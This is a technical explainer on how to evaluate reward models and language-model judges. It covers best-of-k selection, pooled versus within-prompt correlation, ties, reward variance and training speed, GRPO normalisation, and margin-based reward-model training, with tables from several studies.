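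The comparison between lists and pairs is weak evidence, though. On both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two formats rank the leaderboard's eight scalar reward models in the same order, except that one pair of neighbours changes places. On helpfulness, those neighbours' scores differ by only 0.1 points in both formats. With eight models, a swap of neighbours can change a rank correlation by at most 0.17. If the experiment used these eight models and the overall scores for each goal, the advantage of lists depends on two near-ties. The list format alone also cannot explain RMB's lead over RewardBench, since RMB's pairs led RewardBench too. The experiment covers only best-of-5 sampling, because the team considered reinforcement learning too slow and unstable.

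### What larger candidate sets cost

Testing with more candidates per prompt requires sampling and labeling more answers. For a curve up to k = 32, Frick and colleagues sampled 16,000 answers from each of four models for every source benchmark with at least 500 prompts. They could label that many because a program checks whether each answer is correct. For open-ended prompts, a person or a model has to grade every answer.

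Labelling errors also affect best-of-k items more than pairs. If 5% of the answers marked wrong are as good as the right one, a pair has a 5% chance of containing such an answer, a best-of-4 item a 14% chance, and an item with 31 wrong answers an 80% chance. RMB's labels are far from certain, as human annotators checking a sample of 200 pairs agreed with GPT-4's choice 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to items on which two large language models consistently made the same choice, but this did not improve the correlation with results in use.

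Many prompts have no single right answer. For "name a color of the rainbow", Malik and colleagues include several correct answers and require each to score above every wrong one. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess whether answers follow instructions, replaces the single winner with a graph. An arrow connects two answers only if one follows the instructions better than the other, so answers that are equally good or hard to compare can stay unranked.

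Language-model judges are also hard to test this way because they can't easily compare many answers at once. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four answers and 496 for 32. Frick and colleagues therefore gave judges five pairs per prompt, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and used best-of-k curves only for reward models. Malik and colleagues tried asking judges to choose the best of four answers and to rate each answer separately, then reported whichever method worked better for each judge.

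Rating answers separately needs only one call per answer, but it produces ties. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons, and there was almost always a tie for the top score, so the pick was often random. When GPT-5 instead compared two answers directly, its recovery on 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%.

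It is unclear whether this gain carries over to larger sets. In a trial with four answers to each of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% of the possible gain by rating answers separately and 12% by comparing all six pairs, which also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 also did worse with pairs, recovering 69% against 80% with separate ratings, though on only 40 prompts. In an analysis of 3,741 prompts, however, combining GPT-5's verdicts on pairs raised recovery from 21% to 51%, even though hardly any prompt had verdicts for all six pairs. A judge's results on pairs therefore do not reliably predict how well it will choose among four answers.

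## When does correlation with graded scores mislead?

Best-of-k scores depend only on the answer that a reward model ranks first. If someone has graded every answer, say from 0 to 7, an experimenter can use all the grades by correlating them with the rewards. Three coefficients are common, and all of them run from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely a plot of reward against gold score follows a straight line:

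Pearson's r = covariance of reward and gold score / (standard deviation of reward × standard deviation of gold score)

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, it equals 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy on those pairs, so it gives no information beyond pair accuracy.

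Reward models S and T each rank four answers correctly except for one swapped pair of neighbours, so they have the same Kendall (0.67) and Spearman (0.80) correlations. Suppose their rewards equal the gold scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3), except that the two swapped answers have exchanged values. Pearson's coefficient is then 0.95 for S, which swapped two answers of similar quality, and 0.23 for T, which swapped the best answer with a much worse one. Only graded scores can reveal this difference, because a ranking does not record how much better one answer is than the next.

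However, Pearson's coefficient changes when a reward model spaces its rewards differently without changing their order, and a single extreme value can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of automatic scorers for machine translation, gives an example in which one extreme point produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99 while Kendall's is 0.82. Rank-based coefficients ignore this spacing, so they penalise a scorer harshly for reversing two items that are almost equally good, as *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out.

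Grades also take more work to collect than choices between two answers. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts with experience of national or university mathematics contests graded 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Every problem needed its own marking scheme, and the experts held a trial round to align their standards. Two of them graded 41% of the proofs independently, came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and settled larger disagreements by discussion.

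### Pooling over prompts

An experimenter with four answers to each of 1,000 prompts can put all 4,000 points into one calculation. The result, the pooled correlation, can be high simply because some prompts get better answers than others. To see this, split each score into two parts:

score = average score on the prompt + deviation from that average

Selection within a prompt depends only on the deviations, but pooled correlation also includes the averages.

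Here are two prompts with four answers each, scored by two imaginary reward models, U and V:

| Prompt | Gold scores | Rewards from U | Rewards from V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 7, 9, 6, 8 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Hard | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 9, 8, 7, 6 |

U's pooled Pearson correlation is 0.83, but its correlation within each prompt is zero. Its top-scored answer is worth 8 on the easy prompt, where a random choice would average 7.5, and 2 on the hard prompt, where a random choice would average 2.5. The gain and loss cancel, so U's recovery is 0%. V ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly and has a recovery of 100%, yet its pooled correlation is −0.67.

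Something like V can occur in practice, because training on pairs leaves the rewards on each prompt free to shift by a constant. A reward model may therefore give higher rewards to all answers on hard prompts, so a low pooled correlation is weak evidence against a scalar reward model. A language model that grades on a fixed scale has no such free constant, and pooling is more likely to make it look better than it is.

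U has a real counterpart in machine translation. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared 26 automatic scorers with expert ratings of English–German translations. One scorer was a control that was given only the English sentence. Its pooled correlation was 0.26, ranking 13th, ahead of BLEU (0.15), for many years the standard measure in the field. Presumably it had learned which sentences are hard to translate. It gave every translation of a sentence the same score, so it could not be used to choose between them.

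Dilanni and Deutsch propose pooling the differences between translations of the same sentence across all sentences and correlating them. If every prompt has the same number of answers, the result is identical to the correlation between the deviations, usually called the within-prompt correlation. One can also compute a coefficient for each prompt and average them, but with three or four answers per prompt, each coefficient is very noisy. Averaging also gives a prompt whose answers barely differ the same weight as one whose answers differ greatly.

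Some evidence favors pooling. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 ways of computing a correlation, using 32 automatic scorers and 30 sets of human ratings. Pooled Pearson correlation was the best at telling scorers apart and gave the most stable rankings across halves of the data. But a ranking can be stable even if it measures the wrong ability. The control that never saw a translation, for example, would probably score about 0.26 on a fresh set of sentences too.

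### A judge with a pooled correlation of 0.47

Landesberg measured how far the two correlations diverge for a real judge, GPT-5. Each of the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts had four answers. Three came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. Each answer had a gold score between 0 and 1. GPT-5's ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the gold scores, which many developers would accept. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, which helps explain the recovery of 21%.

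The gap arises because most of the variation was between prompts. Differences between prompt averages made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings. Pooled correlation combines the two parts as follows:

pooled r = r_between × √(B_judge × B_gold) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_gold)

Here B is the share of variance between prompts and W is the share within them. The second term is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, so agreement about which answer is better contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge with the same prompt averages but no ability to order answers would still score about 0.41, and one whose deviations from those averages matched the reference perfectly would score only about 0.63.

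Pooling does less harm when the gold score varies mainly within prompts. Landesberg also used 512 maths prompts from the data of Frick and colleagues, where answers are either correct or incorrect and only 30% of the variance lies between prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

If errors were purely random, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, which would give GPT-5 a recovery of 27%. Its actual recovery was lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and departures from the normal model. The rule fails badly in other tests. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap judge, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with GPT-5.2's scores but recovered only 2% of the possible gain. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%, while on 300 from HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers, they were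 0.62 and 50%. The two sets differ in the number of candidates and in how many scores tie. Correlation also covers every answer, whereas recovery depends on the answer the judge ranks first. Within-prompt correlation helps explain a judge's picks, but measuring the picks directly is safer.

The choice of candidates can distort all of these measures. The dataset also has a fifth answer to each prompt, which the Llama model wrote when told to be unhelpful. Including these answers raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four ordinary answers. Subtracting prompt averages does not fix this, because a plainly bad answer adds variation within the prompt. The candidates in a test have to be about as close in quality as those the reward model will score in use.

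Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Pooled correlation was higher than within-prompt correlation for every judge. But it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, while within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Someone who used pooled correlation only to choose a judge would have chosen well here. Five judges are too few to show that this usually happens, and U and V show that it doesn't always.

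Landesberg takes the reference scores as given and acknowledges that they are only proxies for quality, so a judge that shares their biases will look better than it is. The study also included no training runs. Policy-gradient training also compares answers to the same prompt, so weak within-prompt agreement ought to slow it down, but that is an argument by analogy.

### Ties in judges' scores

GPT-5 did poorly partly because it gave many tied ratings. When it rated two answers differently, it rated the better one higher 67.6% of the time. If each tie counts as half a success, the expected result of choosing at random, the figure falls to 55.2%. Ties are common when a language model does the grading. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues studied, a scorer built on GPT-4 gave equal scores to 47% to 70% of pairs, while two scorers trained to output a continuous number did so for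 at most 1.3%.

Kendall's τ has several versions that treat ties differently. The most common, τ_b, adjusts for ties but is undefined when all the answers to a prompt have the same score. Experimenters usually leave such prompts out of the average, which can raise a scorer's average. When Deutsch and colleagues coarsely rounded the ratings of a leading translation scorer, its average τ_b rose by a large margin because many of the hardest sentences now had only tied scores and were left out.

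They recommend a form of pair accuracy that also gives credit when both the scores and the human ratings tie. That makes sense for translations, many of which are equally free of errors. In best-of-n sampling, a tie is harmful only when the answers differ in quality, because the choice between them is then left to chance.

Ties can hide differences that the judge is able to detect. When GPT-5 rated answers separately, it gave equal ratings to 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the two answers in these pairs directly, it named a winner in 98% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Tied pairs account for much of GPT-5's overall gain from direct comparison, but the test also included 500 very easy pairs, which make that gain look larger.

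Breaking ties alone achieves much less. When Landesberg averaged five ratings of each answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The number of values on the rating scale does not seem to be the main problem either. In a simulation, rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%, and only a scale with about five levels lowered it severely. Comparing answers directly seems to capture information that rating each one alone misses, at least when there are only two answers.

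### Graded proofs

Ma and colleagues had human experts grade the candidates in their selection test, which is less common. They first measured how closely language models matched the experts' grades on the 435 proofs, which three models had written for 145 contest problems. Some of the model graders saw a reference solution and the marking scheme as well as the proof. The best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five grades from OpenAI's o3. The results below include the average error in points, the bias (how far the grader overrates proofs on average) and the average Kendall correlation within a problem.

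| Grader | What it sees besides the proof | Error | Bias | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofGrader (five o3 runs) | solution and scheme | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| o3 | solution and scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | solution | 1.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| o3 | nothing | 1.68 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | solution and scheme | 1.34 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | solution and scheme | 2.20 | 1.82 | 0.48 |

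Average error, like pooled correlation, is affected by the overall level of the grades. GPT-4o has a much larger error than o3 with only the solution, but the two order the proofs about equally well. GPT-4o overrates proofs by almost two points on average, and overrating every proof by the same amount would not change which one it picks. The correlations are rough because each comes from only three proofs per problem.

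For the selection test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464. Using ProofGrader to pick the best of 16 gave an average grade of 4.14 out of 7, while always picking the highest-graded proof would have given 4.62. Picking with a version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect gave 2.48, since it could not rank proofs with the same label. Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between 2.48 and 4.62. That percentage measures the gain over the correct-or-incorrect labels, whereas recovery would measure the gain over random choice.

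The first four graders in the table kept the same order in the selection test, which is good evidence that agreement with expert grades carries over to selection. But the result can't be used to choose between error and Kendall's τ as the measure of agreement, because both rank these four graders identically. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o as selectors could have distinguished the two measures, but every selector in the test was built on o3.

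ProofGrader also picked better proofs than two methods in which o3 compared proofs in pairs, either across every pair or in a knockout tournament. For 16 proofs, ProofGrader needs 80 grades, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons and a knockout takes 15. By these counts, Ma and colleagues' claim that comparison takes more computation holds for the full set of pairs but not for the knockout.

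ProofGrader may agree with the experts partly because both used the same marking schemes and the experts could consult an AI-generated assessment before settling on a grade. When o3 used newly generated schemes from the same model that wrote the originals, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, but its Kendall correlation stayed about the same (0.52 against 0.50). The shared scheme seems to have helped o3 match the level of the experts' grades more than their order. As in Landesberg's study, nobody trained a policy with the graders.

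### When averages over prompts are the right measure

Pooled correlation suits decisions that compare scores across prompts, such as discarding every answer in a dataset that scores below a fixed threshold or sending the lowest-scoring answers to a human reviewer. V picks the best answer to each prompt, but it would do both jobs badly because it scores the worst answer to the hard prompt above the best answer to the easy one.

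To rank whole systems, the experimenter instead averages each system's scores over many prompts and correlates these averages with the average human scores. If all the systems answer the same prompts, adding a constant to every score on a prompt shifts all the averages equally and leaves the correlation unchanged. Random errors on single answers also affect the averages less as the number of prompts grows.

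A grader can be unreliable on single answers and still rank systems well. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Google DeepMind's automatic proof grader and human experts each graded proofs from 14 models. The Pearson correlation between their average grades for each model was 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. In a separate test of grading individual proofs, the best language model chose the right one of four grade bands only 54% of the time. Averaging explains part of the contrast, but the models in the second test also had no reference solution or marking guidelines.

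Averaging over many verdicts does not remove a judge's consistent preference for one system's answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems and ranked the systems by the verdicts. Every judge had low agreement with single human votes, partly because one user's vote is noisy. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking of systems was 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.67 for two larger Claude models and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, which strongly favoured Anthropic's systems. More verdicts would not have corrected GPT-6 Luna's ranking. For 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, it did not reliably reach the human conclusion at any sample size up to 100. With only nine systems, the coefficients are coarse, and the drop from 0.89 to 0.67 means four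 more pairs of systems are in the wrong order.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that agreement with people falls quickly when the systems being ranked perform similarly, and that judges that do well on single answers do not always rank systems well. Frick and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a reward model ranks systems and how useful it is in training.

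## Do the gaps between rewards matter?

Pair accuracy and best-of-k accuracy depend only on the order of the rewards, but policy-gradient training also uses the gaps between them. Three easily confused metrics measure those gaps.

### Margin, average margin and reward variance

The margin on a labelled pair is the reward of the better answer minus the reward of the worse one, so it is negative when the reward model gets the order wrong. The average margin over a test set depends on the size of the gaps as well as their direction, so a few large positive margins can outweigh many errors. For example, margins of 10, −1, −1 and −1 average 1.75, although the accuracy is 25%.

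Reward variance needs no labels. It describes how widely the rewards spread over the answers that one policy writes to one prompt:

reward variance = average of (r(y) − average reward)² = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. Let d and d′ be their rewards minus the policy's average reward. The squared margin is then d² + d′² − 2dd′. The first two terms each average to the variance, and the last averages to zero because the draws are independent, so the mean squared margin is twice the variance. For example, if a policy's answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 with equal probability, the variance is 0.5 and the mean squared margin is 1.

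Reward variance is therefore a margin metric that ignores which answer is better. A reward model that ranked every answer in reverse order would have the same variance as one that got every pair right. Reward variance also depends on both the reward model and the policy, so it can't be measured on a benchmark built from other models' answers.

All three quantities depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the margins by 10 and the variance by 100. So an average margin of 3 for one reward model and 0.5 for another doesn't show which model separates answers better. Malik and colleagues treat raw rewards from different reward models as incomparable, and convert them to ranks when they study which language models' answers a reward model favours.

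Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale instead. They draw 10 answers to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy, score all 5,000 with each reward model, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, so the average reward variance is roughly the share of the variation that lies within prompts rather than between them. The drawback is that training on pairs allows rewards to shift a lot from prompt to prompt, and a reward model with such shifts will have a low normalised variance even if it separates the answers to each prompt as well as any other.

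### Why low variance slows training

The argument of Razin and colleagues begins with the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's weights. Without the KL penalty, it is

gradient = average of (r(y) − average reward) × ∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of answer y. Each answer pushes the policy in proportion to how far its reward lies from the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, every push is close to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient can be no longer than the square root of the reward variance times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y).

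A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot. When reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. Any reward measured on its answers, including the gold reward, must then rise slowly. The time needed for a given gain satisfies

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

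where C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. A variance 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum time tenfold. This is only a lower bound, so high variance permits fast training but does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and rewards between −1 and 1.

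A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. The model might give 0.5002, 0.5001 and 0.5000 to the three answers that the policy usually writes, in the right order, and have large gaps only for answers that the policy almost never writes. Another reward model might give one good answer a high reward and rank all the others in reverse. With 100 possible answers, it would order at most 2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy would soon learn the good answer, provided it already wrote that answer fairly often. Razin and colleagues prove both results for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each answer. They also show that, at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning, so the results do not mean that accuracy does harm.

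The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose there are two excellent ways to explain the tides, one with an analogy and one with equations. One reward model gives 1 to the analogy and −1 to everything else, and another gives 1 to the equations and −1 to everything else. A policy that writes the analogy in 10% of its attempts and the equations once in a million has a reward variance of 0.36 under the first model and 0.000004 under the second. The minimum training time is about 45 times as long with the second model. The comparison reverses for a policy with the two frequencies swapped, so a ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can't be right for both policies.

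None of this affects best-of-n sampling, for which Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

### The test with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. Five of the reward models learned from pairs of answers that ArmoRM had labelled. They differed in the share of prompts for which the starting policy had written both answers, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Other language models had written the answers to the remaining prompts.

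The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This flattened model ranks the answers to each prompt correctly but gives almost no signal on that half.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
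| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They drew two answers per prompt, so the margin between the two rewards drove each update.

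After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.26.

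The flattened model accounts for much of the contrast between variance and accuracy. Among the other five reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so each predicts any outcome about as well as the other. The published rank correlations fit only one order of the six models by gold gain: 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, flattened, 0%. Without the flattened model, variance and on-policy accuracy each have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain, while off-policy accuracy has one of −0.3. The evidence against off-policy accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence against accuracy in general.

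The flattened model is also an unusual case of low variance, because training with it resembles training on the gold reward with half the prompts switched off, which would be slow under almost any theory. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of flattened prompts or the factor barely changed the trends. The flattened model still beat the 0% model after one epoch, although its variance was about a third as large.

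They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and the link between variance and gold reward was weaker each time:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
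| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Each figure is a correlation with the gold gain across six reward models. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the combined measure comes near that in most of the experiments. In the row with different initial fine-tuning, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance could explain little of the difference in their gold gains.

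Variance correlated much more strongly with the gain in the reward used for training, at 0.98 in the main experiment. Part of this correlation comes from the units in which the gain is measured. If a policy's answers improve by one standard deviation of the rewards within a prompt, the gain is 0.79 when the variance is 0.63 but 0.56 when it is 0.31.

All these figures also come from early training. In the software that Razin and colleagues used, one epoch covers only half of the prompts. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on imperfect reward models than for those trained on the gold reward itself, and could start to fall. More accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer who stops early may therefore prefer a reward model with high variance, but accuracy matters more in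 longer training.

### Public reward models

A second set of experiments used four published reward models, with scores on RewardBench from 65.4 to 90.9. These are the results for one policy, a version of Llama-3.2-1B that Razin and colleagues had fine-tuned:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Gain in training reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
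| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.56 | 73.7% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.50 | 71.6% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.60 | 73.7% | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.64 | 67.6% | 0.90 | 0.27 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain here, despite its modest benchmark score. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the smallest gain of the four reward models (0.097), and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest (0.124). Both differences are well outside the variation between repeated runs, so the best choice of reward model depended on the policy, as the theory allows.

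Reward variance was a poor guide to these results. For each of the six policies tested, the rank correlation between variance and gold gain across the four reward models was zero or negative, while the correlation between on-policy accuracy and gold gain was positive. Four reward models are very few, and RM-Gemma-2B has a large influence because it had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy for every policy. But developers have to worry about that combination, because RM-Gemma-2B separated answers widely, often in the wrong order, and the policies learned to earn its rewards without improving as much by the gold standard.

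### What survives normalisation inside the optimiser

Multiplying the rewards by a constant raises their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change the trends. They suggest that when the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise dominates the estimate, and larger rewards amplify the noise along with the gradient. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, would also cancel much of a uniform rescaling, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

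GRPO goes further and rescales the rewards on each prompt separately:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The advantage multiplies an answer's contribution to the policy update, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. So do rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, as long as ε is much smaller than the standard deviation. The advantages preserve only the relative spacing of the rewards. With two answers per prompt, one advantage is always 1 and the other −1 unless the rewards tie, so even the relative spacing is lost.

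*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little. When answers are either right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the division doubles the update at p = 50% and multiplies it by about 10 at p = 1%. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO in an idealised version of this setting still maximises a quantity that always rises with p, namely 2 arcsin(√p). The goal on each prompt therefore stays the same, but rare successes count for more.

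On this account, exact gradients should no longer vanish just because a prompt's rewards are close together. *MMR1* (2025), a study of reasoning about images and text, argues that the link between variance and progress still holds in GRPO, with only the constants changed. But those constants include the standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt, so the argument doesn't show how much of the link remains.

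Noise in the gradient estimate is the better reason to expect that low reward variance still matters. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language models as agents, proves a lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the variance doubles the bound if nothing else changes. Drawing more answers per prompt lowers the bound.

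*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) applies the same reasoning to errors in the rewards themselves. If the true quality of the answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, errors make up 8% of the reward variance. If the answers to another prompt are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.1, errors of the same size make up 90% of the variance. Without normalisation, the second prompt's advantages would be about a third as large as the first's. GRPO gives both prompts the same weight, so it trains the policy partly on noise.

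The experiments in that paper fit this account. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division by the standard deviation improved the policy's win rates on two chat benchmarks and made its answers more varied. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing the division made little difference.

In the simple model where reward equals gold reward plus independent noise, GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards but does not change ρ, the within-prompt correlation between reward and gold reward. An answer with an advantage of 1 therefore has a gold reward that is, on average, ρ standard deviations above the mean. The flattened reward model has a ρ of 1 on every prompt, so training on it with GRPO should work nearly as well as training on the gold reward. Razin and colleagues did not test that case; their GRPO runs used only the four public reward models, on three policies. RM-Gemma-2B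 again produced the largest gain in training reward every time but never the largest gain in gold reward.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) applies the theory by adjusting the rewards to raise their variance before GRPO uses them. Such an adjustment has to change the relative spacing of the answers' rewards, because GRPO would cancel a uniform stretch. It is justified only if there is reason to believe that the new spacing is closer to the truth. Widening the gap between two answers helps if they really differ in quality, but otherwise it magnifies an error.

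### The Ties score

A test can measure gaps without normalising them if it compares them with other gaps on the same prompt. The Ties section of RewardBench 2 does this with 102 prompts, including one about the colors of the rainbow, that each have several correct answers. The score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

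Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "violet" 4.4 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The correct answers span 0.6 points and the lowest of them is 3.4 points above "brown", so the model passes on both counts. A second model gives the same answers 9.0, 5.0, 4.4 and 4.0. It also ranks "brown" last, but it scores "red" 4.6 points above "violet" and "violet" only 0.4 points above "brown". A policy trained with it would learn to say "red" much faster than it learned to avoid "brown". Malik and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards one particular correct answer.

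Multiplying all the rewards by 10 or adding a constant to them doesn't change the Ties score. It therefore measures their relative spacing, which GRPO's normalisation also preserves. The Ties score is more useful than the average margin for comparing reward models.

Reward models with similar overall scores can differ a lot on Ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B average 75.8 and 75.5 on the whole benchmark, but score 82.6 and 67.4 on Ties. Training data can matter too. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. A language-model judge has the highest Ties score, 90.6, among the top entries on their leaderboard. Coarse ratings may help judges here, since a judge that gives every correct answer 9 out of 10 and every wrong one 2 would pass easily.

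It is still uncertain whether a good Ties score leads to better training. Across 113 reward models, Ties scores correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores on most other sections of the benchmark did. Malik and colleagues explain that their downstream tasks did not require the skill that Ties tests. Part of the Ties score concerns the gaps between rewards, which could not have affected best-of-n results in any case. The gaps could affect policy-gradient training, but Malik and colleagues compare their PPO results with overall benchmark scores, not with Ties alone.

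### Training reward models to leave larger gaps

Before researchers treated gaps as something to test, some had tried to build them into training. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, started from the observation that reward models gave many pairs margins close to zero. They changed the usual loss to

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

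where σ is the logistic function and m is a target margin. With m = 1, a pair that already has a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training continues to push its two rewards apart.

The target m should be larger when one answer is much better than the other, but ordinary labels don't record how much better it is. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 sort pairs into four grades, from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior", and set m according to the grade. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the test set of the original human preferences.

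Their other method needs no grades. For pairs whose margin is below the average in their training batch, it sets m to that average. It leaves the loss unchanged for the rest. They tried it with five language models on six preference datasets, and accuracy rose in all 30 combinations. The median gain was 0.7 percentage points. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model, while the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained less than 0.8 points on every dataset.

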